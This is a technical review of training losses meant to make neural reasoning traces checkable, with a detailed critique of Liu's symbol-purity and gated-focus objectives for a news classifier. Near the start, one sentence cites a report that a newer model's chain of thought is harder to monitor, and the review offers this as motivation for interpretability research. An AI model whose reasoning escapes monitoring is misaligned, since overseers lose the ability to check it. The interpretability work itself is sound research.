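# Symbol-purity and sparsity training objectives for verifiable neural reasoning traces

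## What makes a reasoning trace checkable

A reasoning trace is a record of intermediate states or steps, offered as an account of how a neural network reached its output. Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct outputs, so its intermediate states are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Some researchers therefore add terms to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One kind of term rewards symbol purity, which means that the network uses internal symbols from a finite set and each symbol should have one meaning. Another kind rewards sparsity, which means that most values of some kind (weights, activations, attention or selected inputs) are zero, so that each decision depends on few parts. Researchers hope that a person or a program can then read and check the trace.

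Liu (2025) gives a small example of such a trace in *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue*. Liu trained a two-layer network to classify news items as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For a headline about the Celtics winning the NBA championship, the network outputs Sports with the trace 227 → 227, which means that both layers produced symbol 227, one of 256 possible symbols. The trace also includes two gate values, 0.41 and 0.89. Each is a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales how much the pathway carrying the symbol contributes. Liu interprets the repeated symbol as confirmation and the rising gate value as growing confidence.

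Liu also prints a trace for a headline about the war in Iraq. Liu's software read this trace off the stored record of a similar article. The chain is again 227 → 227, the gate values are 0.405 and 0.885, and the output is World. Anyone relying on either trace would want to know what 227 stands for, since it can precede two different labels, and whether the label would have changed if the network had arrived at another symbol. If both records are accurate, something other than the chain must have determined the label, and they would want to know what it was.

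Two concerns motivate this work. Methods that explain a network after training have to simplify it, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the resulting explanation may reflect the chosen simplification as well as the real mechanism. The chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer can also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for auditing techniques that look beyond the chain of thought.

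### How a network produces symbols

The state of a network at a given layer is a vector, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. Vector quantization turns this vector into a symbol by rounding. Most later work builds on the version in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), which used it to compress images and speech. The network keeps a codebook, a learned table of vectors, one per symbol. To round a state, the network finds the nearest codebook vector and passes it on in place of the state. The symbol is that vector's position in the table.

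Suppose the state has two dimensions and the codebook has three entries. The table gives the squared distance from each entry to two different states.

| Symbol | Codebook vector | Distance to state A = (0.9, 0.4) | Distance to state B = (0.6, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 5.57 | 3.05 |

Both states round to symbol 1, so the next layer receives (1, 0) in both cases and the difference between A and B is lost. This loss makes the method attractive for checking. Continuous states hardly ever repeat exactly, but symbols recur, so one can list every input that produced a given symbol and count the labels. With 256 entries, a single symbol carries at most 8 bits.

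Rounding stops the network from learning in the usual way. Training uses gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each number in the network moved slightly. If the first coordinate of A moves from 0.9 to 0.91, the symbol is still 1, the rounded vector is still (1, 0), and the loss does not change. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the layers before the rounding learn nothing.

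The straight-through estimator gets around this by ignoring the rounding during the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. It copies the gradient at the rounded vector, unchanged, to the original state. Suppose the gradient at (1, 0) is (1, −2), so lowering the first coordinate and raising the second would reduce the loss. An update that subtracts a quarter of this gradient from A moves it to (0.65, 0.9). Its squared distance is now 0.43 to symbol 2 and 0.93 to symbol 1, so the network produces symbol 2 on the next pass.

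*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, describes it as clearly biased and notes that, for a hard threshold, the estimate has the right sign with a single layer but is not guaranteed to with more. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) also describes the estimate as biased when used for vector quantization, but says the method is still effective. The bias affects which symbols the network learns, but it does not make the trace inaccurate, because the network does round when it runs forward.

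One more piece is necessary. The copied gradient skips the codebook, so the codebook vectors would never move. van den Oord and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss:

‖sg[x] − c‖² + β‖x − sg[c]‖²

Here x is the state, c is the nearest codebook vector, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the expression in brackets as a constant. The first term pulls the codebook vector towards the state, in the example from (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.4). The second keeps the state close to the codebook vector, with a weight β that they set to 0.25. Neither term involves a label or a concept, so vector quantization alone produces a short list of possible states without specifying what any of them stands for.

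### Why single units are hard to read

We can inspect the value of each unit in an ordinary network, but we still need symbols because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of the colour red) than it has dimensions, so single units mix meanings.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* with three colours in two dimensions. Red is the vector (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. A mixture is the sum of its colours, each scaled by its amount. The first unit is −1/2 for both pure green and pure blue, so nobody can tell them apart from that unit alone. Reading both units separates these two colours, but it doesn't separate all mixtures.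 A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, gives (1/3, 0). A salmon, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, gives the same vector, because the first unit is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the green and blue cancel in the second. Rounding could not separate them either, since any codebook assigns identical vectors the same symbol.

The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are present at once. Each vector then has a single reading, but salmon and white, which need all three colours, can no longer be represented. Networks can use superposition for the same reason, because if most features are absent most of the time, they seldom interfere. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important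 and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

Both kinds of training term address this problem. A purity term pushes each symbol towards one meaning, so that the reader sees an item from a list instead of a blend. Limiting the number of nonzero weights means that a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels. Gao and colleagues argue that the network is then less likely to spread one concept over many of them. The word "sparsity" can mislead here, because sparse weights are meant to discourage superposition, while sparse features, those that rarely occur, encourage it.

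### Faithful or only plausible

A neat trace can still misrepresent the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it.

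An explanation can help people without being faithful, so helpfulness cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. A person's opinion that an explanation is good cannot establish faithfulness either, because someone who already knew how the network worked would not need the explanation.

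Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies directly to networks with built-in symbols. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, had argued that researchers should design interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be tested in the same way as any other. They cite attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one position in a text draws on another, as a warning, because researchers took them for explanations before others cast doubt on them. They also think that a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is hopeless, because an explanation that is shorter than the computation must leave something out. It is more useful to ask how faithful a trace is for particular tasks and inputs.

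### Three requirements

A reasoning trace can be faithful without being checkable. For example, a printout of every activation in the network would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to check the reasoning. A trace made of symbols is checkable only if the symbols have stable, known meanings, the output depends on them, and no computation that decides the output bypasses them.

A symbol's "meaning" can be an output label or a human concept, and it matters which. Liu's purity term ties symbols to output labels, so a perfectly pure symbol would always accompany one label, such as Sports. Such a symbol is easy to interpret, but it mostly repeats the answer. Concept bottleneck models aim for human concepts. In these models, all information for the decision must pass through a layer of scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak", from which the network predicts a bird's species.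 A checker can compare these scores with the photograph, but the names may still be wrong. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe how a score named "curved beak" could track signs of the species elsewhere in the image. The last layer then learns to use the score as evidence about the species, and it will use the score the same way after a person has corrected it to match the beak.

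A symbol with the right meaning may still have no effect on the output, so a checker also needs evidence that changing the symbol changes the output as its meaning predicts. The standard test is the interchange intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as taking an internal state that the network computed for one input, inserting it while the network processes another input, and seeing whether the output changes as hypothesized. If symbol 12 meant World and symbol 40 meant Sports, then replacing 40 with 12 during a basketball story should change the label from Sports to World. A change to Business would count against the hypothesis, even though the output did depend on the symbol. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies the formal theory and a graded measure called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of such swaps in which the network's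 output matches the proposed explanation's prediction.

A model's prediction can bypass the concepts that are meant to explain it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) studies models that add a sidechannel, a second route around the concepts, because the concepts alone do not hold enough information for accurate predictions. In the paper's extreme case, the sidechannel is one neuron that encodes the class label, so the prediction does not depend on the concepts even though the final layer is linear and readable. The paper tests for this by replacing the sidechannel's content with something that does not depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same.

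Liu's network has a route of this kind by design. It does not pass on the rounded vector alone. It computes

x + g · W(z)

where x is the original state, z is the codebook vector, W is a learned matrix and g is the gate. Take the two states from the rounding example, let W leave vectors unchanged, and set g to 0.89. State A becomes (1.79, 0.4) and state B becomes (1.49, −0.3). Both have symbol 1 in the trace, and the next layer can still tell them apart. The gate scales only the symbol's contribution, so even a gate value of 1 leaves the original state at full strength.

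A symbol or score can also carry information beyond its stated meaning, which researchers call leakage. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "curved beak present", but the difference between them may give information about the species. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes that difference but does not necessarily remove the leakage. Saralajew and colleagues note that if every image of a species has the same concept labels in training, a row of yes-or-no values can serve as a code for the species.

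### Testing by removal and by exchange

Ablation means removing or freezing a part of a network to see what changes. Researchers often use mean ablation, which holds the part at its average value over a set of inputs. Later layers then receive a typical value that contains no information about the current input.

The part under test is usually a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails when the circuit is ablated, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats running both tests as standard practice. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two pathways each carry the label, either one is sufficient but not necessary, whereas if the output requires two parts to agree, each part is necessary but not sufficient.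 In a network like Liu's, the original state may duplicate what the symbol carries, in which case deleting the symbol would change nothing.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns the pair into scores. Let m be some measure of performance, averaged over inputs:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(intact) − m(all ablated))

completeness = (m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)) / (m(intact) − m(all ablated))

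A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. "Faithfulness" in this formula measures sufficiency, which is much narrower than what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by the word.

"Sufficiency" has a second sense. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, study how language models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". They measure the gap between the log probabilities of the two verbs. For necessity, they mean-ablate a component and measure what fraction of the gap disappears. For sufficiency, they leave the rest of the network running, replace the component's activations with those from the other sentence, and measure what fraction of the way the gap moves to its value for that sentence. For example, suppose the gap is 3 for the singular sentence and −3 for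 the plural one. If ablation reduces the singular gap to 0.6, necessity is (3 − 0.6)/3 = 0.8. If the replacement moves it to −1.5, sufficiency is (3 + 1.5)/(3 + 3) = 0.75. They prefer the replacement because it is hard to say what "everything else" consists of when the component is a single neuron or attention head.

An exchange is weaker evidence against a bypass than ablating the rest of the network, because it can succeed while other routes to the output remain active. But it does provide evidence about what a component represents, since the verb shifts towards "are" only if the component carries information about the subject's number. A circuit can pass both ablation tests without anyone knowing what any of its neurons represent.

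## What purity and sparsity losses reward

It would be easier to find out what a network's parts represent if training had already given them meanings. Liu attempts this in the last stage of training the news classifier, with a loss that has three terms:

L = L_task + λ₁ L_purity + λ₂ L_focus

The task loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The symbol purity loss is meant to tie each symbol to one label, and the gated focus loss trains the gate values. Liu sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by hand. The paper's abstract describes the two added terms as objectives for "symbol purity and decision sparsity", but the formulas only partly match this description.

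### The symbol purity loss

Training processes the data in batches. For each symbol in a batch, Liu counts the true labels of the articles that produced it and turns the counts into proportions. P(World | 12), for example, is the share of World articles among those that produced symbol 12. The loss is

L_purity = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | zᵢ)

where N is the number of articles in the batch, yᵢ is the true label of article i and zᵢ is its symbol. An article adds more to the loss if its label is rare among the articles that share its symbol.

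Articles with the same label and the same symbol add the same amount, so we can group them. Let n(c,k) be the number of articles with label c and symbol k, and n(k) the number with symbol k. Then

L_purity = −Σₖ Σ_c (n(c,k)/N) log (n(c,k)/n(k))

This is the estimated conditional entropy of the label given the symbol, written H(C|K). It measures how much uncertainty about the label remains, on average, once the symbol is known, and its unit is bits if the logarithms are base 2. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) uses the same formula to score clustering, which sorts items into groups without seeing their labels.

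Suppose a batch contains four World and four Sports articles. If every World article produces symbol 12 and every Sports article produces symbol 40, all the proportions are 1 and the loss is 0. If one article of each kind switches to the other symbol, each symbol has three articles with one label and one with the other. The six articles in the majority then contribute 0.415 bits each and the other two contribute 2 bits each, so the loss is (6 × 0.415 + 2 × 2)/8 = 0.81 bits. If each symbol had two articles of each kind, the loss would be 1 bit, the same as the uncertainty about an article's label without knowing its symbol.

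The formula can score symbols, but as it stands it cannot train the network to produce better ones. Like the rounding step, the counts have zero gradient. The straight-through estimator does not help, because the counts depend only on the codebook vector's position in the table and not on its coordinates, so there is no gradient to copy. Liu specifies the estimator for the rounding step but gives no replacement for the counts. With hard counts, λ₁ has no effect on the weights, so any gain in purity would have to come from something else, such as the task loss or the choice of training articles.

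Soft assignment would solve this problem. Each state counts partly towards several symbols, with more weight on the nearer ones. State A in the rounding example had squared distances of 0.17, 1.17 and 5.57 from the three codebook vectors. One way to compute the weights is softmax, which exponentiates the negative squared distances and divides each result by the sum of the results. State A then adds 0.73 to the count for symbol 1, 0.27 to symbol 2 and 0.003 to symbol 3. A small movement of A changes these amounts, so the loss has a useful gradient.

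### Zero loss with meaningless symbols

Even with a working gradient, the loss has undesirable solutions. If every article in a batch produces a different symbol, all the proportions are 1 and the loss is exactly zero, whatever the symbols mean. Rosenberg and Hirschberg describe the same degenerate solution for clusters. The textbook section *Evaluation of clustering* (2008) describes it for a simpler measure, also called purity, which is the share of items that belong to the most common class in their cluster. The problem also affects neural networks that learn discrete units. *HuBERT* (2021), which sorts short frames of speech into units, notes that purity would reach 100 per cent if every frame had its own unit. Purity scores are therefore hard to compare between systems with different numbers of units.

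Liu's network has 256 symbols, and the paper does not give the batch size. If the network chose symbols at random, a batch of eight articles would contain eight different symbols about 90 per cent of the time. Repeats would be common in a batch of 64, but with four equally common labels the average loss would still be only about 0.17 bits. If Liu counted the same random symbols over all 18,000 training articles, the loss would be close to the maximum of 2 bits. A low loss within a batch can therefore be due to the batch being small, and a purity figure is informative only if it is based on many more articles than there are symbols.

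The loss also places no limit on how many symbols share a label. Liu writes that minimizing it forces articles with similar labels onto the same symbol, but this does not follow. Sports articles could be scattered over fifty symbols at no cost, as long as no article with another label used them. Rosenberg and Hirschberg treat this as a separate requirement, completeness, which concerns H(K|C), the uncertainty about the symbol for someone who knows the label. They turn each entropy into a score between 0 and 1:

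homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K)/H(C)

completeness = 1 − H(K|C)/H(K)

H(C) and H(K) are the uncertainties about the label and the symbol with no other information. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. The table shows the V-measure for the batch of eight.

| Symbols in the batch | Purity loss (bits) | Uncertainty about the symbol given the label (bits) | V-measure |
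|---|---|---|---|
| One for World, one for Sports | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same two, with one stray article each way | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| One symbol for all eight articles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight different symbols | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The purity loss does not distinguish the first row from the last. Adding a completeness term would separate them, but it may not be the right fix for a reasoning trace. Separate symbols for basketball and football would lower completeness, yet a reader would learn more from them than from a single symbol for Sports. A reader also cannot tell from the labels alone whether a network has split Sports sensibly or at random.

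With exactly one symbol per label, the trace would only repeat the answer. The purity loss uses no property of the article except its label, and it discourages symbols that stand for reasons, since a reason often applies to more than one label. A symbol for competition that appeared equally often in Sports and Business articles would add 1 bit per article to the loss. Yet Liu advises readers of traces that a symbol may represent an abstract concept that crosses categories, and gives competition as an example.

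The formula also uses the true labels rather than the network's predictions. If the network classifies a Sports article as World, the loss is still lowest when the article produces the usual Sports symbol. A symbol can therefore have high purity even if it plays no part in the decision.

### Purity and non-ambiguity

Some related work uses "purity" in a nearly opposite sense. *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* (Lorello and Lippi, 2023) lists properties that symbols need if networks are to reason with them. Two of these are non-ambiguity, which means that different entities do not share a symbol, and purity, which means that each entity has as few symbols as possible, ideally one. Liu's purity is a form of non-ambiguity in which the entities are output labels. Lorello and Lippi's purity is close to completeness, for which Liu has no term.

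Lorello and Lippi measure purity and non-ambiguity from a table of counts with a row for each entity and a column for each symbol. Purity is the average entropy of the rows, non-ambiguity is the average entropy of the columns, and zero is the best value for each. In their example, five entities produce six symbols over 32 occurrences. Entity A uses four different symbols, so its row has an entropy of 1.79 bits, while entities D and E use one symbol each, so their rows have an entropy of 0. The row average is 0.87. The column entropies are 0, 0.54, 0.47, 0.81, 0 and 1.5, which average 0.55, although the paper reports 0.40.

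Liu's loss would give 0.57 bits for the same table. The results differ slightly because Liu's formula weights each symbol by how often it occurs, whereas Lorello and Lippi weight all symbols equally. The gap can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 articles produce 100 symbols, of which 99 occur once and one occurs 901 times, split evenly between two labels. The unweighted average is 0.01 bits and the weighted average is 0.90. Using the unweighted average would make the symbols look almost perfect, although nine articles in ten have a symbol that leaves their label undecided.

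In the same paper, Lorello and Lippi tested what happens when a network has more symbols than it needs. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, with a layer that turned each image into a string of between 4 and 24 bits. Each distinct string counts as a symbol, so the number of possible symbols rises from 16 to almost 17 million. As the strings grew longer, non-ambiguity improved towards zero in every version of the experiment, even in a baseline where no learning objective shaped the strings, though it improved more slowly there. Purity, in Lorello and Lippi's sense, worsened because the networks spread each digit over more strings. This is the degenerate solution of the purity loss on real images. Because non-ambiguity improved even in the baseline, a non-ambiguity score needs a comparison with untrained symbols.

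Lorello and Lippi measured both properties against the digits, concepts that a person can see in the image. One of their tasks was to predict the sum of two digits. A symbol that always stood for the digit 3 would be perfectly unambiguous by their measure, but it would score badly on a purity loss computed from the output label because it would appear with many different sums.

Their list also includes composability, the ability to combine symbols into larger structures, which they consider hard to measure. The purity loss scores symbols individually, so it gives no meaning to their order. It does not make 227 → 227 mean anything more than the same symbol occurring twice, though Liu reads the sequence as a confirmation.

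### The gated focus loss

Liu's other added term concerns the gates. For each article, let r be 1 if the network's prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let ḡ be the gate value averaged over the layers. The loss is the binary cross-entropy between the two:

L_focus = −(1/N) Σᵢ [rᵢ log ḡᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − ḡᵢ)]

Liu intends the gate to approach 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. But the network computes the gate from the article alone, without access to the true label. Consider a group of articles that look alike to the gate, so that all of them receive the same value g, and suppose the network classifies a fraction p of them correctly. The average loss for the group is

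−p log g − (1 − p) log(1 − g)

The slope of the loss with respect to the gate value g is −p/g + (1 − p)/(1 − g), where p is the probability that the network is correct. The slope is negative when g is below p and positive when g is above it, so the loss is lowest when g = p. If the network is right 90 per cent of the time, the loss with natural logarithms is 0.33 at a gate of 0.9, 0.47 at 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.08 at 0.1.

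A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists log loss, the formula used here, as a popular example. Such losses train a classifier to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9 are correct. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explicitly uses almost the same formula for this purpose, training a separate score that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. It multiplies the first term by the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the training data, which changes the optimal score. If 90 per cent of those answers are correct, the ratio is 1/9, and the best score for an answer with a 0.9 chance of being correct is 0.5. Liu's formula has no such weight, so the best score for that answer is still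 0.9.

A network may not reach this optimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that the true probabilities minimize a proper loss over all possible predictors, but the best predictor from a limited family can still be uncalibrated. Liu's gate is a single layer whose only input is the first token's state vector, so its family is fairly limited. In the degenerate case where the network classifies all its training articles correctly, r is always 1 and the loss falls as every gate approaches 1, however badly the network does on new articles.

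Even a well-calibrated gate is weaker evidence than Liu's interpretation requires. The value of r depends on whether the whole network was correct, not on whether the symbol helped, so the loss pushes the gate up even when the original state supplied the correct answer. The formula also uses only the average over layers, so the order of the values does not affect the loss. The gates in the Celtics trace, 0.41 and 0.89, average 0.65, and the loss would be the same for 0.89 followed by 0.41, or for 0.65 twice. The loss therefore does not train the gates to show confidence growing from one layer to the next.

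The focus loss does not train sparsity either. It pushes a network that is right 90 per cent of the time towards gates near 0.9, so the symbol pathway is almost fully open for most decisions, and better accuracy would open it further. The gate cannot reach zero because it comes from a sigmoid, whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, and even a gate of zero would remove only the symbol. The attention mask that Liu calls sparse also comes from a sigmoid, and none of the three terms penalises the number of positions that the mask leaves open.

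### Penalties that produce zeros

Other methods do set values to exactly zero. The table compares them on the vector v = (1.5, 1.0, 0.2, −0.3), which could hold weights or activations. The first three methods replace each entry vᵢ with the number a that minimizes ½(vᵢ − a)² plus a penalty of strength λ = 0.4. The other three apply a fixed rule to the whole vector.

| Method | Penalty or rule | Result |
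|---|---|---|
| L2 | ½λ times the square of a | (1.07, 0.71, 0.14, −0.21) |
| L1 | λ times the absolute value of a | (1.1, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| L0 | λ if a is not zero | (1.5, 1.0, 0, 0) |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | keep the two largest values | (1.5, 1.0, 0, 0) |
| Softmax | exponentiate and divide by the total | (0.49, 0.30, 0.13, 0.08) |
| Sparsemax | subtract a threshold and cut off at zero | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) |

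The L2 penalty divides every entry by 1.4. Its pressure on an entry weakens as the entry shrinks, so no nonzero entry reaches zero. The L1 penalty applies the same pressure at every size. For a positive entry, the slope of the total cost is a − v + λ, which is zero at a = v − λ. If v is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every positive a, so the minimum is at zero. L1 therefore moves each entry towards zero by 0.4, or by less if it reaches zero first. This sets 0.2 and −0.3 to zero but also reduces 1.5 to 1.1.

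Researchers have measured this shrinkage in sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the L1 penalty helps select which features are active but also distorts the estimates of their strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested for this by holding the dictionary fixed and solving for the feature activations that best reconstructed the original network's activations. The feature activations tended to increase in autoencoders trained with L1, but not in those that kept only the k largest values. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found the same difference. L1 can therefore select the right features for a trace but understate their strength, which matters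 if a reader ranks the features by strength or applies a cut-off.

L0 adds the same penalty for every nonzero entry, whatever its size. Setting an entry v to zero adds an error of ½v², which is 1.125 for 1.5 and 0.5 for 1.0, so a penalty of 0.4 per entry leaves both in place. Removing 0.2 or −0.3 adds an error of less than 0.05, so both are dropped. The remaining entries keep their full values. L0 is difficult to optimize because a count of nonzero entries, like Liu's count of labels, has a zero gradient almost everywhere.

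*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) solves this with random gates that can close completely. The method draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly at both ends, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, for example, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then exactly 0, while a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Training can then penalize the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly as the network adjusts each gate's probability of being open. This gate and penalty would be a much more natural choice for decision sparsity than Liu's sigmoid.

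Keeping only the k largest values fixes the L0 count in advance, so no sparsity penalty is needed. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, chose this method for its sparse autoencoders to avoid shrinkage. But k is the same for every input, so with k = 2, the vector (1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 0) loses a large value and (1.5, 0.01, 0, 0) keeps a negligible one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also associates the method with dead features, which are dictionary entries that the autoencoder stops using.

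Attention raises a slightly different problem because its weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Softmax achieves this but never gives an exact zero. Dividing the inputs by a small number, called the temperature, only makes the small weights smaller. At a temperature of 0.1, the third weight in the example is about two millionths. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) instead proposes using the nearest vector to v whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. To find it, one subtracts a threshold from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the total is 1. Keeping the first two entries of v gives a threshold of (1.5 + 1.0 − 1)/2 = 0.75. The other two entries, 0.2 and −0.3, are below this threshold, so the result is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0).

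Sparsemax, unlike top-k, lets the number of nonzero weights vary with the input, and it can leave all of them nonzero. *SSN* (2019) gives the example (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which sparsemax returns unchanged because it already adds up to 1.

### Sparse weights, activations and circuits

Zeros in a network reduce a reader's work in different ways, depending on where they occur. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defines the three terms. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means most features are not connected to most other features. Weight sparsity means most of the network's weights are zero.

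Activation sparsity does not imply circuit sparsity. Suppose two successive layers each have 10,000 features, of which 100 are active for a given input. The reader has only 200 active features to consider, but if every feature in the first layer affects every feature in the second, the active features have 100 × 100 = 10,000 connections between them. If each feature in the second layer depended on only three in the first, there would be at most 300 such connections. Conversely, a layer in which each output depends on a single input has very sparse connections even if every unit is always active.

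*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains directly for sparse connections. The method fits one sparse autoencoder to the input of a language model block and another to the block's output, keeping the k largest features in each. It also penalizes the Jacobian, a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. At most k² entries can be nonzero for a given input, and the penalty pushes most of those towards zero.

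Weight sparsity leads to circuit sparsity without a second network if one treats the trained network's neurons and channels as its features. Gao and colleagues do this and measure a circuit by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with two edges. In their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, whereas they allow one activation in four to be nonzero. They distinguish their models from mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of many subnetworks. Almost all of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are nonzero, so the subnetworks that an input passes through can be as tangled as an ordinary network.

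## A news classifier trained with both losses

Liu applied the purity and focus losses to one network, the two-layer news classifier that produced the Celtics trace. The evidence about it is Liu's own single-author report of August 2025. A month earlier, *AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) had introduced the same kind of symbols as messages between agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error. Liu argued that such agents develop useful messages without the extra incentives that other researchers had built into their training. In the classifier, the symbols are a record of the network's reasoning for people to inspect, rather than messages to another agent.

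### Inside the network

The network reads an article as a string of lower-case characters, cut or padded to 100 characters, or roughly one sentence. Each character becomes a vector of 128 numbers. Two transformer layers then use attention to add information from other positions to each vector. Each layer also rounds its state to one of 256 codebook vectors, so the trace has two symbols.

A symbol affects its layer through an attention mask and through the gate. To build the mask, the network multiplies the codebook vector by two learned matrices and obtains two lists of numbers, q and k, with one entry per position. The mask value for position i drawing on position j is

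sigmoid(qᵢkⱼ + b)

where b is a bias. If qᵢ is 2, b is 0, and k is 1 at one position and −1 at another, the mask values are 0.88 and 0.12. Nothing in the formula depends on the article except the symbol, so all articles with the same symbol in a layer have the same mask there, whatever words they contain.

Liu calls this mask sparse and writes that it weights the attention scores. If these are the scores before softmax, a small mask value moves a score towards zero, which raises negative scores, so it does not reliably exclude a position. A score of −3 multiplied by 0.12 becomes −0.36, and its exponential, which determines the attention weight, rises from 0.05 to 0.70. The usual way to exclude a position is to add a large negative number to its score.

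The network adds the symbol's contribution, scaled by the gate, to the original state, so information can bypass the symbols. Liu presents this as an advantage because the network can vary how much it relies on its symbols instead of passing every decision through them. But it makes the trace much harder to check, because the label can depend on the original state as well as the second symbol. If the second layer passed on only its codebook vector, the second symbol alone would determine the label, and a reader could list all 256 cases in a table.

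Liu reads a gate value near 1 as strong reliance on the symbol, but the symbol's contribution also depends on the length of the vector that the gate scales. If the original state has length 10 and the symbol's vector has length 0.5, a gate of 0.89 adds a vector of length 0.45, less than 5 per cent of the state's length. Liu does not report these lengths, so the gate values alone do not show how much the symbols contributed.

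### The training phases and the data filter

Liu trains the network in three phases, numbered 0 to 2. Phase 0 fits the codebook without labels by training the encoder to reconstruct the articles' text. Phase 1 trains the whole network to classify, using the task loss and the two codebook terms. Liu also records how the phase 1 network handled each training article, including its symbols and gate values. Phase 2 uses this record to select articles and trains the network again, now with the purity and focus losses.

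The published loss for phase 2 leaves out the codebook terms, so it would not move the codebook vectors. An article's symbol can still change during phase 2, because the task and focus losses can move its state closer to a different codebook vector. But neither of those losses rewards purity, and the purity loss as published has no gradient, so the selection of articles could well explain any gain.

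An article passes Liu's filter if it meets three conditions:

- both layers produce the same symbol;
- both gate values are above 0.5;
- the article's true label is the one that occurs most often with that symbol in the record.

The gate condition may exclude very few articles. Liu reports that the gate values after phase 1 were mostly close to 1, even though the network was wrong about half the time. The only term that ties the gate to correct predictions is the focus loss, which starts in phase 2. Liu therefore uses the gate to find articles that the network handles with confidence before any part of the training has made it a measure of confidence.

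The label condition creates a bigger problem because it guarantees perfect purity among the articles that pass. Suppose symbol 10 occurs most often with Sports. The filter then removes every World, Business and Sci/Tech article with symbol 10, so the remaining articles with that symbol are all Sports, and the purity loss on them is zero before phase 2 starts.

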